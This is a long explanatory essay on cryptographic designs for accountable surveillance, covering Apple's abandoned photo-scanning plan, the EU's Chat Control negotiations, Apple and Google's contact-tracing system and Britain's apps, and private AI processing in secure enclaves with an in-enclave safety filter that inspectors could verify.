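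Green and colleagues say they aren't proposing ARLEAS for real use. Criminals could defeat it by encrypting their messages before putting them into the app. This version also works only for messages sent after the police post their entry, while investigators often want older ones. Green and colleagues prove that accountable access to past messages would require encryption that only someone who can prove that a condition has been met can unlock. General-purpose encryption of this kind probably can't exist, and they consider such access cryptographically implausible.

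Another approach is to make surveillance expensive. In *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata*, Wright and Varia (2018) apply what they call "crumple zones" to phone records. A phone company would encrypt each call record with a separate weak key. The government could break a key by trying every possibility, but it would have to spend a substantial amount on computing. In their example, each record costs $8 to break and each person makes 100 calls a month, so watching one suspect would cost about $10,000 a year and watching all 300 million Americans would cost $2.88 trillion.

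The police need no warrant to break these keys and leave no public trace when they do. The price, like Drexler's limit on the number of searches, protects the population much better than it protects a government's opponents, since watching 1,000 of them would cost under $10 million a year. Computing also gets cheaper. If the cost halved every two years, a record that costs $8 to break today would cost 25 cents in a decade. Varia told GCN (2018) that he would change the main puzzle every year or two in a related scheme that protects messages, but a new puzzle can't protect records an agency has already copied.

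### Monteiro's objection

If cryptographers fixed all the technical faults, opponents of government access could no longer object on grounds of security. To show what that objection leaves out, Monteiro imagines a law that requires every phone to store a key that police could use only after seizing the phone, and that bans police from buying hacking tools. Monteiro suggests that the ban could make phones safer overall, because police spending on these tools encourages people to keep software flaws secret instead of reporting them. If privacy meant only security, this law would count as expanding privacy, even though it would give the state a way into every phone.

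His example shows that even a perfectly secure protocol needs a separate justification for imposing it on everyone. A tower search that reveals only the robbers still depends on a system that keeps everyone's movements searchable. Monteiro thinks it matters that such systems cover the whole population and run constantly, whether or not anyone is suspected, as Apple's photo scanning would have done.

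*Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) proposes a more specific test, under which a search that exposes only the guilty is reasonable only if officials conduct it even-handedly, and an arrest based on it is reasonable only for conduct bad enough to deserve prison. The article starts from a 1984 dissent in which Justice William Brennan imagined a device that could detect cocaine on anyone it was aimed at. Brennan wanted to know both how accurate the device would be and whether the police would use it randomly or selectively. The tower protocol could be accurate and still fail the requirement of even-handedness if the police used it for robberies in some neighbourhoods but not others.

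Feigenbaum and Ford answer objections of this kind on practical grounds. They argue that police and intelligence agencies have always operated on communications networks and will continue to because voters want them to catch criminals. They conclude that researchers should give these agencies tools that technically enforce legal limits. This argument is persuasive for tower dumps because the police already get the full lists. A law that made them use the protocol instead would deny them the records of about 149,999 people and give them nothing new.

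The answer is weaker for encrypted messages, and Segal and colleagues explicitly don't extend their proposal to backdoors in personal devices. ARLEAS would give the police a standing way to read messages they can't now get from the company carrying them. Police sometimes get these messages by other means, and Monteiro cites a report that more than 2,000 American agencies had bought tools for breaking into phones. But being able to break into some phones doesn't show that every message should include a second copy for the police.

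Even for phone records, Feigenbaum and Ford take today's networks as given, though they concede that engineers may one day be able to route calls without creating so much revealing data. Agencies that relied on the data would resist the change, and a privacy-preserving way to search it would make their resistance easier to defend. Feigenbaum and Ford also worry that officials might misrepresent a narrow result about matching lists as proof that mass surveillance is harmless. The two still think the research is worth these risks, as long as governments accept public rules, open-source tools and divided keys in return.

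A government that can already order the readable lists has little reason to accept a search that withholds them. Feigenbaum and Ford hope that courts will reject evidence from bulk searches, so that agencies start to want tools whose results a judge will admit. A federal judge, Miranda Du, later ruled that a tower dump is a search and that the police had used a general warrant, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. She still let the prosecution use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. *Judge Rules Blanket Search of Cell Tower Data Unconstitutional*, a page posted by bradac56, quotes the ruling.

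## Apple's photo scanning: who writes the list

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, against a secret list of child sexual abuse images. Like the tower search, the system used private set intersection, so Apple would learn about matches and little else. But the FBI's lists came from phone companies' routine records, and anybody could understand that a match meant a phone had been near several banks. For Apple's list, somebody had to decide, image by image, what the phones should look for, and hardly anyone may legally look at the images to check those decisions.

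Monteiro recounts that other companies already searched for such images on their own servers, using matching software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA. This method works only if the company can read its customers' photos. Apple could have done the same, and critics had faulted it for reporting very few images. Some observers guessed that it wanted a method that would still work after it encrypted iCloud so thoroughly that it could no longer read the photos.

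### From a fingerprint to a report

An ordinary hash function gives a picture a completely different fingerprint if one pixel changes, so anyone could avoid a match with a listed fingerprint by cropping the photo slightly. Apple wrote a program called NeuralHash that gives the same fingerprint to different versions of one picture. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) shows a colour photo and a black-and-white copy with identical fingerprints.

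The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse images, and similar organisations would send Apple the fingerprints of known images. Apple would scramble the fingerprints with a secret number and put the result on every phone as part of the operating system. Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection PSI protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) describes the matching method as a threshold version of private set intersection, which reveals the overlap between two lists only if it is large enough.

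The arithmetic resembles that of the tower search, and the prime number is again 23. In this example, Apple's secret exponent is 3 and the list holds one banned image, with fingerprint 7. Apple divides 7³ by 23 and puts the remainder, 21, on every phone. It also supplies a base number, 2, and the value of 2³, which is 8.

For each photo, the phone picks two random numbers, say 5 and 1. It uses them to make a key from Apple's scrambled numbers, 21⁵ × 8¹, which leaves 20. The phone uses this key to lock a small file that Apple calls a safety voucher. It then applies the same random numbers to the photo's fingerprint and the base number, and sends Apple the result with the locked voucher. If the photo is the banned image, the phone sends 7⁵ × 2¹, which leaves 11. Apple raises 11 to its secret exponent and gets 20, so the voucher opens. If the photo has fingerprint 10, the phone sends 15, and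 Apple gets 17, which doesn't open the voucher.

In general, let x be the banned fingerprint, y the photo's fingerprint, a Apple's secret exponent, b and c the phone's random numbers, and g the base number. Apple calculates the left side of this equation and the phone calculates the right:

(y^b × g^c)^a = (x^a)^b × (g^a)^c mod p.

With suitably chosen numbers, the two sides are equal only when y equals x. The phone's owner can't find out whether a photo matched, because that requires Apple's secret exponent.

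Behind this first lock, a second one protects a low-resolution copy of the photo, and each matching voucher supplies only one share of the second lock's key. This is a threshold key like the one described earlier, but it uses a curve instead of a straight line, so it takes more points to find the secret. Apple planned to start with a threshold of 30 matches. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers that look like matches, so that Apple couldn't count the real ones in an account below the threshold.

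Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could open only the matching vouchers. Its servers would compare the low-resolution copies with the list again, using a different kind of fingerprint, and then pass them to an employee. If the employee confirmed that they showed child abuse, Apple would close the account and report its owner to NCMEC, which works with the police. Apple included the threshold and the later checks because fingerprints sometimes match by accident and people can deliberately make harmless pictures that match. Researchers made such pictures within days of obtaining NeuralHash.

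### What the outside experts assessed

Apple published favourable statements from three outside experts, two of whom Monteiro quotes. David Forsyth wrote that Apple's approach protected privacy better than any other that he knew of. Mihir Bellare wrote that Apple had found a way to detect and report offenders while respecting the personal nature of people's photos. Both were comparing it with the usual method, in which a company examines everybody's photos on its servers, and considering what Apple would learn about the photos that didn't match.

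Their praise was fair on that comparison. Monteiro notes that even the best-known critique of Apple's plan didn't claim the plan was riskier than scanning on servers, though it did warn that a scanner on every phone would give attackers something new to exploit. Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk report in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* that hardly anyone questioned the mathematical proofs.

But the proofs covered only the matching method, not the other software Apple would have run alongside it. Canetti and colleagues found a leak that they believe nobody had discussed in several years of argument about the system. To save space, Apple encrypts each stored photo with a key derived from the photo itself, so identical files stay identical after encryption, even in different customers' accounts. Suppose two customers store the same banned image, and one passes the threshold while the other has no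 other matches. Once Apple identifies the image in the first customer's account, it can search other accounts for the same encrypted file and find the second customer, even though it had promised to learn nothing about anyone below the threshold. Canetti and colleagues think American law would probably have required Apple to report both customers.

They found it by drawing the whole system in three layers. The innermost contains what the cryptography guarantees, the next contains ordinary software that people have to trust, and the outermost contains human decisions that nobody could write a program to make, such as which images to ban. Apple's promises had to be reworded to fit these layers. The system could reveal to Apple's staff only images that someone at NCMEC had designated as child abuse, which is a weaker promise than revealing only child abuse images. Even the weaker promise assumes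 that Apple's software used the list it was given. The experts' praise is compatible with both promises, but the weaker one shows iPhone owners that they have to trust NCMEC and Apple's software.

### Apple's safeguards for the list

Apple couldn't check the list itself because, by its own account, NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally hold the images. In a review of the system's security, Apple (2021) therefore assumed that wrong images might get onto the list, by mistake or because somebody had coerced the people who compile it.

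Apple's main safeguard was to use only fingerprints that at least two child-safety organisations, in countries under different governments, had independently supplied. If the American list contained images A, B and C and a British list contained B, C and D, Apple would use B and C. An American official who wanted to find people with a certain political poster would have to get it onto both lists. The safeguard also meant that Apple would miss abuse images that only one of the organisations had found.

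Apple also planned to publish a fingerprint of the entire scrambled list with each version of its operating system. Users could compare it with the one shown in their phone's settings, and outside researchers could inspect the software that calculated it. The published fingerprint would act as a commitment, so Apple couldn't quietly give a dissident a different list from everyone else's. An auditor could visit Apple to confirm that it had combined the organisations' lists correctly, without seeing any images or unscrambled fingerprints. But nobody could tell the fingerprint of a list containing political posters from that of a list without them. Canetti and colleagues add that Apple never specified the details of the audits.

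The last safeguard was the human reviewer. Apple's reviewers would judge whether the pictures showed child abuse, not just whether they matched the list. If a political poster got onto the list, the reviewers would see that it wasn't child abuse and wouldn't report anyone. Garfinkel's encrypted classifier gives the email company no such check.

Together these obstacles would make secret misuse difficult. A government would have to corrupt lists in two countries, choose enough images that its opponents would have 30 of them in their accounts, and get Apple's reviewers to cooperate. Searching for a single leaked document would not work unless Apple lowered the 30-image threshold. Apple said it might change the threshold as it learned more about false matches, but would keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion.

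The safeguards do much less against a government that acts openly. A parliament could pass a law that requires Apple to use a national list, lower the threshold and report whatever its reviewers find. Apple promised to refuse all requests to add other kinds of images, but a company that sells phones in a country can't promise to ignore that country's laws. Monteiro recounts that in a later, related dispute, British officials ordered Apple to disable the stronger iCloud encryption it had eventually introduced. Apple challenged the order in court but also withdrew the feature from British customers.

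### "Bugs in our Pockets"

Fourteen specialists in computer security and cryptography set out the case against such systems in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021), published two months after Apple's announcement. They included Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped invent modern cryptography in the 1970s. The paper covers client-side scanning in general, meaning searches for forbidden material on people's own devices instead of on a company's servers. It argues that such scanning creates serious risks for everyone's security and privacy while giving the police help of doubtful value. Offenders can evade it, for example by altering or encrypting images before uploading them, and the people who run it can abuse it with or without official permission.

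Canetti and colleagues summarise the objection that officials could abuse Apple's system because nothing technical limited it to child abuse images. NeuralHash compares pictures without regard to their subject, so it would find copies of a satirical cartoon if someone put the cartoon's fingerprint on the list. The police would need more equipment, staff and warrants to turn a wiretap on one suspect into a search of the whole country, whereas Apple would only need to add a line to a file. Abelson and colleagues point out that democratic societies have relied partly on the cost of searching to restrain the police, which is also why Wright and Varia wanted to make each call record expensive to decrypt.

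Abelson and colleagues object most deeply to searching everyone. They write that "bulk scanning of everyone's private data, all the time, without warrant or suspicion" crosses a red line. This objection would hold even if the list were perfect, and Monteiro uses this part of the critique to argue that privacy must involve more than security.

One reply is that a scan which reveals nothing about innocent people does them no harm, just as a sniffer dog does no harm to a traveller whose bag it ignores. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, takes roughly this view of matching known images, which it calls effective and privacy-preserving. The reply is strong for an unchanging list of abuse images, because nobody has a legitimate reason to keep 30 of them on a phone. It is weaker if the list can change, because the phone's owner has no say in the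 changes and no way to notice them. The objection to bulk scanning is therefore closely connected to the objection about the list.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, had reached similar conclusions as designers of a system much like Apple's, which they described shortly before Apple's announcement. According to Canetti and colleagues, the pair's discussion of its limitations already contained many of the criticisms Apple would face, even though they had every reason to defend the technology. They understood how well the matching worked but couldn't offer a technical way to limit the list to its intended purpose.

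### Letting the public check a secret list

Kulshrestha and Mayer then worked with Sarah Scheffler to try to fix part of the problem. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) proposes three ways to let ordinary people check such a system while the list stays secret.

Several child-safety organisations, and perhaps civil liberties groups, could certify the list's contents, and each user's phone could confirm that it held exactly the list the groups had approved. Apple had planned for an auditor to confirm its work privately. This proposal would let anyone check the approvals without trusting Apple's account of them.

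The company can also prove that a particular lawful picture isn't on the list. A news agency might want to know whether phones are looking for its photograph of a protest. In the example with the prime number 23, suppose the photograph has fingerprint 10. The company raises 10 to its secret exponent and announces the result, 11. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same exponent as for the list. The scrambled list contains only 21, so everyone can see that the photograph isn't there, and nobody learns the exponent or the banned fingerprint.

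Finally, the system can eventually notify people whose photos the company opened by mistake. Under Apple's plan, an innocent person whose account passed the threshold might never have found out that an employee had looked at their photos. If many people at a political party received these notices, they could compare them and suspect that somebody had tampered with the list.

These checks address much of the complaint that citizens can't verify the system. They would be especially useful against a secret search for a famous image, because the people most likely to worry about it could ask whether it was on the list. But people can only ask about images they know of and have copies of. If a government searched for photographs of a secret prison to identify who took them, the public would have no copies to ask about. A company also couldn't answer every question, because offenders would use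 the service to learn which of their images were safe to keep. Somebody would have to decide who may ask and about what.

Certification requires the public to trust the certifiers, because the public can't legally inspect the images. The certifiers must look at the images themselves or trust those who do. Somebody also has to choose the certifiers, and a government that funds or licenses the child-safety organisations may have influence over all of them. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology can't fully settle whether people should trust the list. Their proofs can show that certain groups approved the list in use and that certain pictures aren't on it, but not that everything on it belongs there. The same difficulty arises when AI companies write filters to catch dangerous requests.

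The checks also don't prevent a legislature from openly widening the list. If a law added terrorist propaganda and the certifiers approved the new entries, every proof would still be valid. People would know their phones were searching for something new, which would help them campaign against it, but they would need votes or a court ruling to stop it.

### Why Apple gave up

Apple postponed the system in September 2021, within a month of announcing it, and abandoned it in December 2022. It explained its reasons most fully in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that wanted Apple to detect abuse images in iCloud. Erik Neuenschwander, who was responsible for user privacy and child safety at Apple, wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. He also warned that searching for one kind of material would make bulk surveillance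 possible and create demand to search for other kinds and to search other encrypted services.

Apple's second reason was the objection that critics had raised in 2021, which its own security review had tried to answer with the two-country rule and a promise to refuse. Apple did not say that the matching method had failed, but it had stopped relying on safeguards that it had designed and had commercial reasons to defend. The decision doesn't prove that the safeguards would have failed, since bad publicity could have led to the same result, but it suggests that Apple no longer expected to control how others would use the system.

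### The European Union's proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that would have let authorities order companies to scan even encrypted messages, which would have required client-side scanning. Opponents call the proposal "Chat Control". *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a report that the member states dropped the explicit obligation to scan from their negotiating position in November 2025. Opponents said the new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

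A temporary EU law, renewed in July 2026 and expiring on 3 April 2028, lets companies scan messages that aren't end-to-end encrypted. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. Negotiators are now arguing about what the permanent law should allow. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the privacy group anoni.net, describes a leaked German diplomatic cable that records their positions. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known abuse images, new abuse images that aren't on any list, and grooming, which means adults approaching children online to abuse them. Some other governments would allow searches only for known images. The European Parliament also wants to limit searches to known images, and wants them to target particular users and require advance approval, reportedly from a judge.

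In June the negotiators provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, but that agreement now looks less secure. Ireland is chairing the member states' negotiations, and Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that it proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, in a document leaked on 1 December. The German Bar Association warned that companies could then scan messages on people's phones before encrypting them. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the negotiators aim to finish on 8 December, but they still disagreed about the main points when Reuter wrote.

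Both sides have been lobbying hard. The Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children would be at risk unless the negotiators agreed "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Breyer, a long-standing campaigner against the proposal, publicised an open letter in which nearly 600 scientists opposed indiscriminate scanning (2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The law's campaigners have a serious case, since abuse is widespread and unencrypted services already find some of it. Spain's representative told the other governments that Spanish groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok alone.

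The cable shows how the scope of a search can grow without any secret tampering. Apple proposed to look for copies of known images and treated that narrow scope as a protection, stressing that NeuralHash could detect only whether two pictures were the same and couldn't judge what was in a new one. Several European governments now want searches that judge new content, and France and Hungary have said they won't accept a law without grooming detection.

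A company that looks for new abuse images or grooming has to use AI to decide what a picture shows or what an adult means by a message. Scheffler and colleagues' checks depend on a list. With them, a news agency can ask for proof that its photograph isn't on the list, but no list can include conversations that haven't been written yet. An auditor could confirm which AI model a company was running and test it on sample conversations, but would still have to decide what counts as grooming and how many innocent families' messages the company may open to find it.

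## Contact tracing on phones: private data, company control

In 2020, a year before it announced its photo-scanning plan, Apple worked with Google to build a system that compared data on people's phones with a list from people who had tested positive for COVID-19. Only the phone's owner learned of a match, whereas under the photo-scanning plan only Apple would have. The system kept governments from getting records of who had met whom, but it also let the two companies decide how governments could use phones to trace an epidemic.

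Contact tracers traditionally ask infected people whom they have been near and then warn those contacts. But people can't name the strangers who sat near them on a train, and interviews take time. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer et al., 2020) cites an estimate that about half of transmission happened before the infected person had symptoms, so warnings had to be fast. The paper presents DP-3T, a protocol that a group of mostly European academics designed so that phones could do part of the work. Apple and Google based their system, Exposure Notification, on it.

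### Ann and Ben on a train

Suppose two strangers, Ann and Ben, sit near each other on a train. Each day Ann's phone picks a random key, k, and keeps it secret. About every 10 minutes the phone uses the key to calculate a new identifier,

identifier = F(k, j),

where j is the number of the 10-minute interval and F is a function whose results look random to anyone who doesn't have k. The phone broadcasts the identifier over Bluetooth, a short-range radio, and Ben's phone stores it with the strength of the signal. A shop that recorded identifiers at its door couldn't tell that Ann had come back the next day, because the two numbers would look unrelated.

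If Ann tests positive, she can choose to upload her keys for the past two weeks to the health authority's server. Every other phone downloads these 14 keys, uses them to recreate about 2,000 identifiers, and checks for matches among the identifiers it has stored. Ben's phone finds a match, estimates his risk from the signal strength and the length of the contact, and warns him. The server receives Ann's keys but no record that she was near Ben, and the health authority doesn't learn that Ben got a warning unless he gets in touch.

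In a centralised system, Ann's phone would instead upload the identifiers it had received, and a server that could link them to their owners would warn Ben. Veale (2020), in *Data Justice and COVID-19*, writes that Singapore's early app in effect broadcast an identity card that only the state could read. If 10,000 infected people each uploaded 50 contacts, the government would hold half a million records of who had been near whom. Most of the contacts would be healthy people who had never agreed to the upload.

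Troncoso and colleagues preferred their design because the server never receives these records, so its operator can't misuse them and no court or minister can force the operator to hand them over. The system would also wind down on its own after the epidemic, because people would stop uploading keys, and phones and servers delete data after 14 days.

Michael Veale, a legal scholar who helped design DP-3T, and his colleague Orla Lynskey explained to a parliamentary committee why British promises about a central database weren't enough. They wrote in *Supplementary Written Evidence* (2020) that such systems typically have a master key that turns all of a phone's changing identifiers into one permanent identifier. British law made it a crime to re-identify people in the data without the consent of the body responsible for it, but that body was the health service itself. The plans didn't rule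 out sharing the data with the Home Office to enforce immigration law. Chatham House, a British research institute, reports that leaked advice later suggested ministers might get the power to identify people in the data.

Lynskey and Veale acknowledge that with DP-3T, as with all such systems, a determined snoop could work out whether a neighbour was infected. DP-3T's designers deliberately left out any way to find places where infections clustered, because it would have required sensitive location data. That was a reasonable choice, but it was also a decision about public health policy, and a health authority might have made it differently.

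### The companies' terms

Apple and Google announced their plan on 10 April 2020 and released the software on 20 May. MacRumors' *Apple and Google Launch COVID-19 Exposure Notification API* (2020) quotes them as saying that public health agencies would now "take the lead". But the agencies couldn't easily do without the companies. To prevent covert commercial tracking, Apple limited what apps could do with Bluetooth when they weren't on the screen, and a contact-tracing app that works only on the screen is of little use. The companies lifted the limit only for apps that used their system. They also gave health authorities' apps no way to get the list of identifiers a phone had received from other phones, which a central database needs.

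The terms of use set other limits. Linux Foundation Public Health's *Getting Started*, a guide for developers, explains that a health authority had to apply to both companies on official letterhead, probably with a letter from its own office or from the head of government. Google's *Exposure Notifications Service Additional Terms* allowed one app per country unless the country took a regional approach or Google agreed to an exception. According to VentureBeat, the companies told reporters this would reduce fragmentation and get more people to use the apps. Apple (2020) told American attorneys general that its terms barred apps from using the data for anything unrelated to COVID-19. A Google representative testified to Canadian legislators that the company had to make sure governments respected its terms before their apps went live (openparliament.ca, 2020).

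Buzzell (2020), in *Public Goods From Private Data*, adds that the companies could disable an app at any time and that they supplied the method for calculating risk, letting health authorities adjust only some preset values. He argues that the software enforced a theory of what health authorities may do. Health authorities have long had legal power to compel people to provide information for contact tracing, but through the apps they could get only what each user agreed to give and the companies allowed. Google later extended its rules beyond contact tracing. When some authorities wanted to add vaccination and test certificates to their apps, Google recommended against it and set minimum requirements for those that went ahead.

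The companies held three of the four powers of oversight. They wrote the rules for the apps, judged whether each app complied, and could enforce that judgment by keeping an app off nearly every smartphone in the country. Neither they nor governments had the fourth power, seeing people's contacts, because the companies had designed the system to prevent it. Health authorities still decided who counted as infected and what people should do after a warning.

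### Britain's two apps

The British government began building a centralised app in March 2020 and started a trial on the Isle of Wight on 5 May. Tests were scarce, so it planned to let people report their own symptoms and wanted a central server that could look for false reports. Officials also hoped that centralised data would help them spot local outbreaks and send fewer needless warnings. All the public health experts Chatham House interviewed considered centralised data essential for studying the epidemic, but Lynskey and Veale argued that decentralised apps could also supply data to epidemiologists.

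The app failed on iPhones before anyone could settle that argument. Two locked iPhones couldn't detect each other unless a nearby Android phone woke them. On 18 June the government abandoned the app, after spending about £11.8 million. Edwards, a law professor writing in the same book as Veale, reports that the head of the tracing programme said the app would detect only 4 per cent of iPhones. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, complained that Apple wouldn't make the change the app needed to work, and accused the company of not doing enough to help "democratically elected governments".

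A replacement app that used the companies' system came out in England and Wales on 24 September 2020 and had more than 21 million downloads by the end of the year. University College London's *Enabling privacy-preserving COVID-19 proximity tracing globally* cites a statistical analysis by Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, which estimated that the app had prevented about 594,000 cases by then. The estimate is uncertain, partly because people who install such an app may also be more careful in other ways, but even a much smaller number would mean that a tracing app could help without a central list of contacts.

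The companies intervened again the following spring. The new app let people scan a code at the door of a pub or shop, and the phone kept a private record of the visit. If local officials later declared the place a hotspot, the app warned its visitors. The government wanted to update the app to ask infected users to upload their lists of venues, so that warnings could go out without waiting for local officials. Meyer (2021) reported in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles* on 12 April 2021 that Apple and Google had blocked the update the week before, because they barred apps that used their system from collecting location data. The health department said it had "delayed" the feature and was still talking to its partners.

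The rule had a good purpose. Lynskey and Veale had warned that anyone who combines a person's location with a record of their contacts also learns where the contacts were. But Google's *An update on Exposure Notifications* describes a ban on requesting or collecting "device location", and a list of codes that people chose to scan is arguably something else. Apple and Google, which had written the rule, also decided whether it covered this case. Scotland avoided the dispute by putting venue check-ins in a separate app, so the rule kept visit histories out of the app that had special access to Bluetooth but didn't stop a government from collecting them.

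### Sharon's and Veale's arguments

The philosopher Tamar Sharon warned about this kind of influence before Britain's second app existed. *Blind-sided by privacy?* (Sharon, 2020) draws on Michael Walzer's theory that a just society keeps its "spheres" separate, so that an advantage in one doesn't become dominance in another. Winning an election, for instance, shouldn't get anyone better medical care. Apple and Google had a legitimate advantage in making phones and software. In Sharon's view, they turned it into influence over medicine, where expertise in epidemics should count, and then over politics, where decision-makers should answer to voters. She calls this "sphere transgression" and argues that it can happen without any loss of privacy. Good privacy protection may even make it easier, because it wins over experts who would otherwise object.

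Her argument about medicine is weaker. She fears that software will displace the skill of human tracers, who can ask whether a wall separated two people and help a family get through quarantine. But Troncoso and colleagues designed DP-3T to complement human tracers, and it was the British government that passed over its local public health teams in favour of private contractors.

The argument about politics has better support. Even a representative of Latvia, which adopted the companies' system, compared the negotiations to running into a "Silicon Valley-built brick wall". Sharon also shows that praise for the system's privacy was widespread, with one consultant calling the companies "the most efficient privacy regulators in the world". The praise only partly hid the shift of power, since France was publicly calling Apple's refusal an attack on its sovereignty. But people who complained about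 the companies' power risked seeming to care less about privacy than Google did.

Veale reached a similar conclusion, although he had helped to design the protocol. He wrote that "we built a tool that preserved confidentiality", but that it could still be used to exert power. He noted that Google was experimenting with ways to personalise advertising on each user's own device, which would keep the data confidential but still let the company influence people much as it does now. He thought it strange that designers of privacy technology usually assume people can refuse software, when individuals and even governments have little control over what runs on their phones. Whoever controls the operating system decides which protocols can run, including the private ones. A system that relied on secure enclaves would depend on chip makers in a similar way.

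Veale told Liva (2020), in an interview in *A scientist's opinion*, that tracing apps needed people's absolute trust that nobody could misuse their data, and that centralised systems couldn't provide it. He still held this view when he later argued that solving this problem left another one unsolved.

### A check on governments, or a transfer of power?

The companies' defenders reply that somebody had to refuse governments that wanted centralised data. Techdirt's *The Case For Contact Tracing Apps* argues that firms operating in nearly every country need rules that hold up under the worst governments. If Apple had let Britain build a central list of contacts, it would have struggled to refuse a government that wanted to know whom dissidents were meeting. Germany, Italy and Denmark all switched to the companies' system after planning centralised apps. Singapore kept its centralised system,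 and in January 2021 a minister, Desmond Tan, told parliament that the police could obtain its data for criminal investigations, although the government had earlier said the data was only for contact tracing. The companies' position also had democratic support in Europe. A week after they announced their plan, the European Parliament demanded that apps store all their data in decentralised form.

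The refusal to allow central lists was therefore a real check on governments, and it had some of the features of a good law. The companies announced it in advance and applied it to rich democracies as well as dictatorships. They also built it into the operating system, which Veale thought would help them resist later pressure because they couldn't quickly change such basic software. The decision about venue lists was more like a private ruling, because the companies were interpreting their own terms in a dispute they were part of. In both cases power also moved to people the public couldn't remove. British voters could vote out the ministers who wanted a central database, but not the executives who refused to allow one. Jim Killock, director of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign, said in a statement quoted by Meyer that people should worry about both the companies' ability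 to block the government and the government's appetite for surveillance powers and personal data.

The companies' power also depended on how willing governments were to resist it. France and Hungary kept centralised apps and accepted the disadvantages. Veale found it odd that governments complained about lost sovereignty but showed little interest in using their legal powers over the companies. Britain's later order against Apple's iCloud encryption showed that companies are least able to refuse a government that is determined to use such powers. Veale saw a risk in encouraging governments to use them, because laws that gave the public more control over phones could also let a state abolish end-to-end encryption.

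A narrower law could have kept the protection and taken some of the decisions away from the companies. Edwards, Veale, Lynskey and others drafted one in April 2020, mainly to address abuses that no app design could prevent, such as an employer demanding to see a worker's phone. It would have made it illegal to force people to install a tracing app or show its contents, set a deadline for deleting the data, and created an independent commissioner to review the safeguards. Parliament could have used the same law to ban central lists of contacts and let the commissioner decide disputes such as the one over venues. Hancock said on 22 May 2020 that new legislation was not immediately needed, less than four weeks before the government abandoned its app.

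## Private AI services: checking for misuse without reading chats

A contact-tracing app can compare numbers on the phone itself, but the best AI models are far too big for a phone. When somebody asks a chatbot a question, the phone sends it to a data centre, where the model has to read it to answer it. The company that runs the data centre can promise not to look, but its customers can't check the promise, and a court can order the company to hand over whatever it has kept.

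Apple and Meta now run AI services in which the model processes questions inside a secure enclave, where the company shouldn't be able to see them. Apple announced its Private Cloud Compute in 2024. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing, at first to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest wording. In May 2026, Meta announced plans to extend the system to whole conversations with its chatbot, under the name Incognito Chat. If these services work, safety overseers might use the same equipment to check that a company blocks dangerous requests, without anyone reading what its customers write.

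### Carla's question

Suppose Carla, who looks after her diabetic father, opens an Incognito Chat and asks how much insulin would kill someone. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical guide last updated in October 2026, describes what happens next.

Carla's phone first gets an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing whose. It then sends the request through a relay that belongs to another company, Fastly, which can see her internet address but not her question. Meta can see that an encrypted request has arrived but has to choose a server for it without knowing who sent it, so a dishonest employee who had tampered with one server couldn't steer Carla to it.

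Before it sends the question, the phone finds out what software the server is running. It sends a new random number, n. The enclave makes a new pair of keys, one public and one secret, and the AMD chip underneath signs a report. In simplified form,

report = Sign(h, H(K), n),

where h is the fingerprint of the software, K is the enclave's public key and H is a hash function. The phone checks the signature using AMD's root key, which Meta has built into the app. It also checks for proof that h is in a log of approved software, which a third company, Cloudflare, maintains, and that Meta hasn't since withdrawn that version. The random number shows that the report is new, and the public key ties it to this particular connection. If any check fails, the phone doesn't send the question.

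If every check succeeds, the phone encrypts the question so that only the enclave can read it. The program that receives it may pass it to several AI models in other enclaves, after checking each one in the same way. The enclave sends back an encrypted answer and keeps no copy, so if Carla asks a follow-up question, her phone has to resend the earlier conversation.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a similar procedure, in which an iPhone encrypts each request for a small group of servers verified to be running publicly listed software. Apple originally used only its own chips, but in June 2026 it announced that its most demanding requests would go to Google's data centres, which use chips from Nvidia, Intel and Google. Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new version of Siri depends on this arrangement. Apple said in *Expanding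 Private Cloud Compute* that it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

Most people still talk to chatbots whose makers can read everything. Meta was still introducing Incognito Chat in August, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire (2026) thought the engineering was no longer the obstacle, but left open whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would follow Meta for any of their services.

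### A filter inside the enclave

Gloria Z wrote her post on enclaves during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group that has drafted a treaty to restrict the most powerful systems. The views are her own. She calls the choice between verifiability and privacy a false one because customers and inspectors both need to know which software the server is running. Carla wants to know that it deletes her chat, and an inspector wants to know that it checks every chat for misuse. Both can identify the software from the chip's signed report.

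Gloria Z therefore suggests requiring every request to pass through safety filters and access controls inside the enclave. The software would also log how much computation each request used. Conversations flagged by the filters would go to a second private AI system, which would decide what to do. The inspector would examine the software without seeing any conversations. The inspector needn't work for a government, and Gloria Z suggests outsiders could use the same method to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance.

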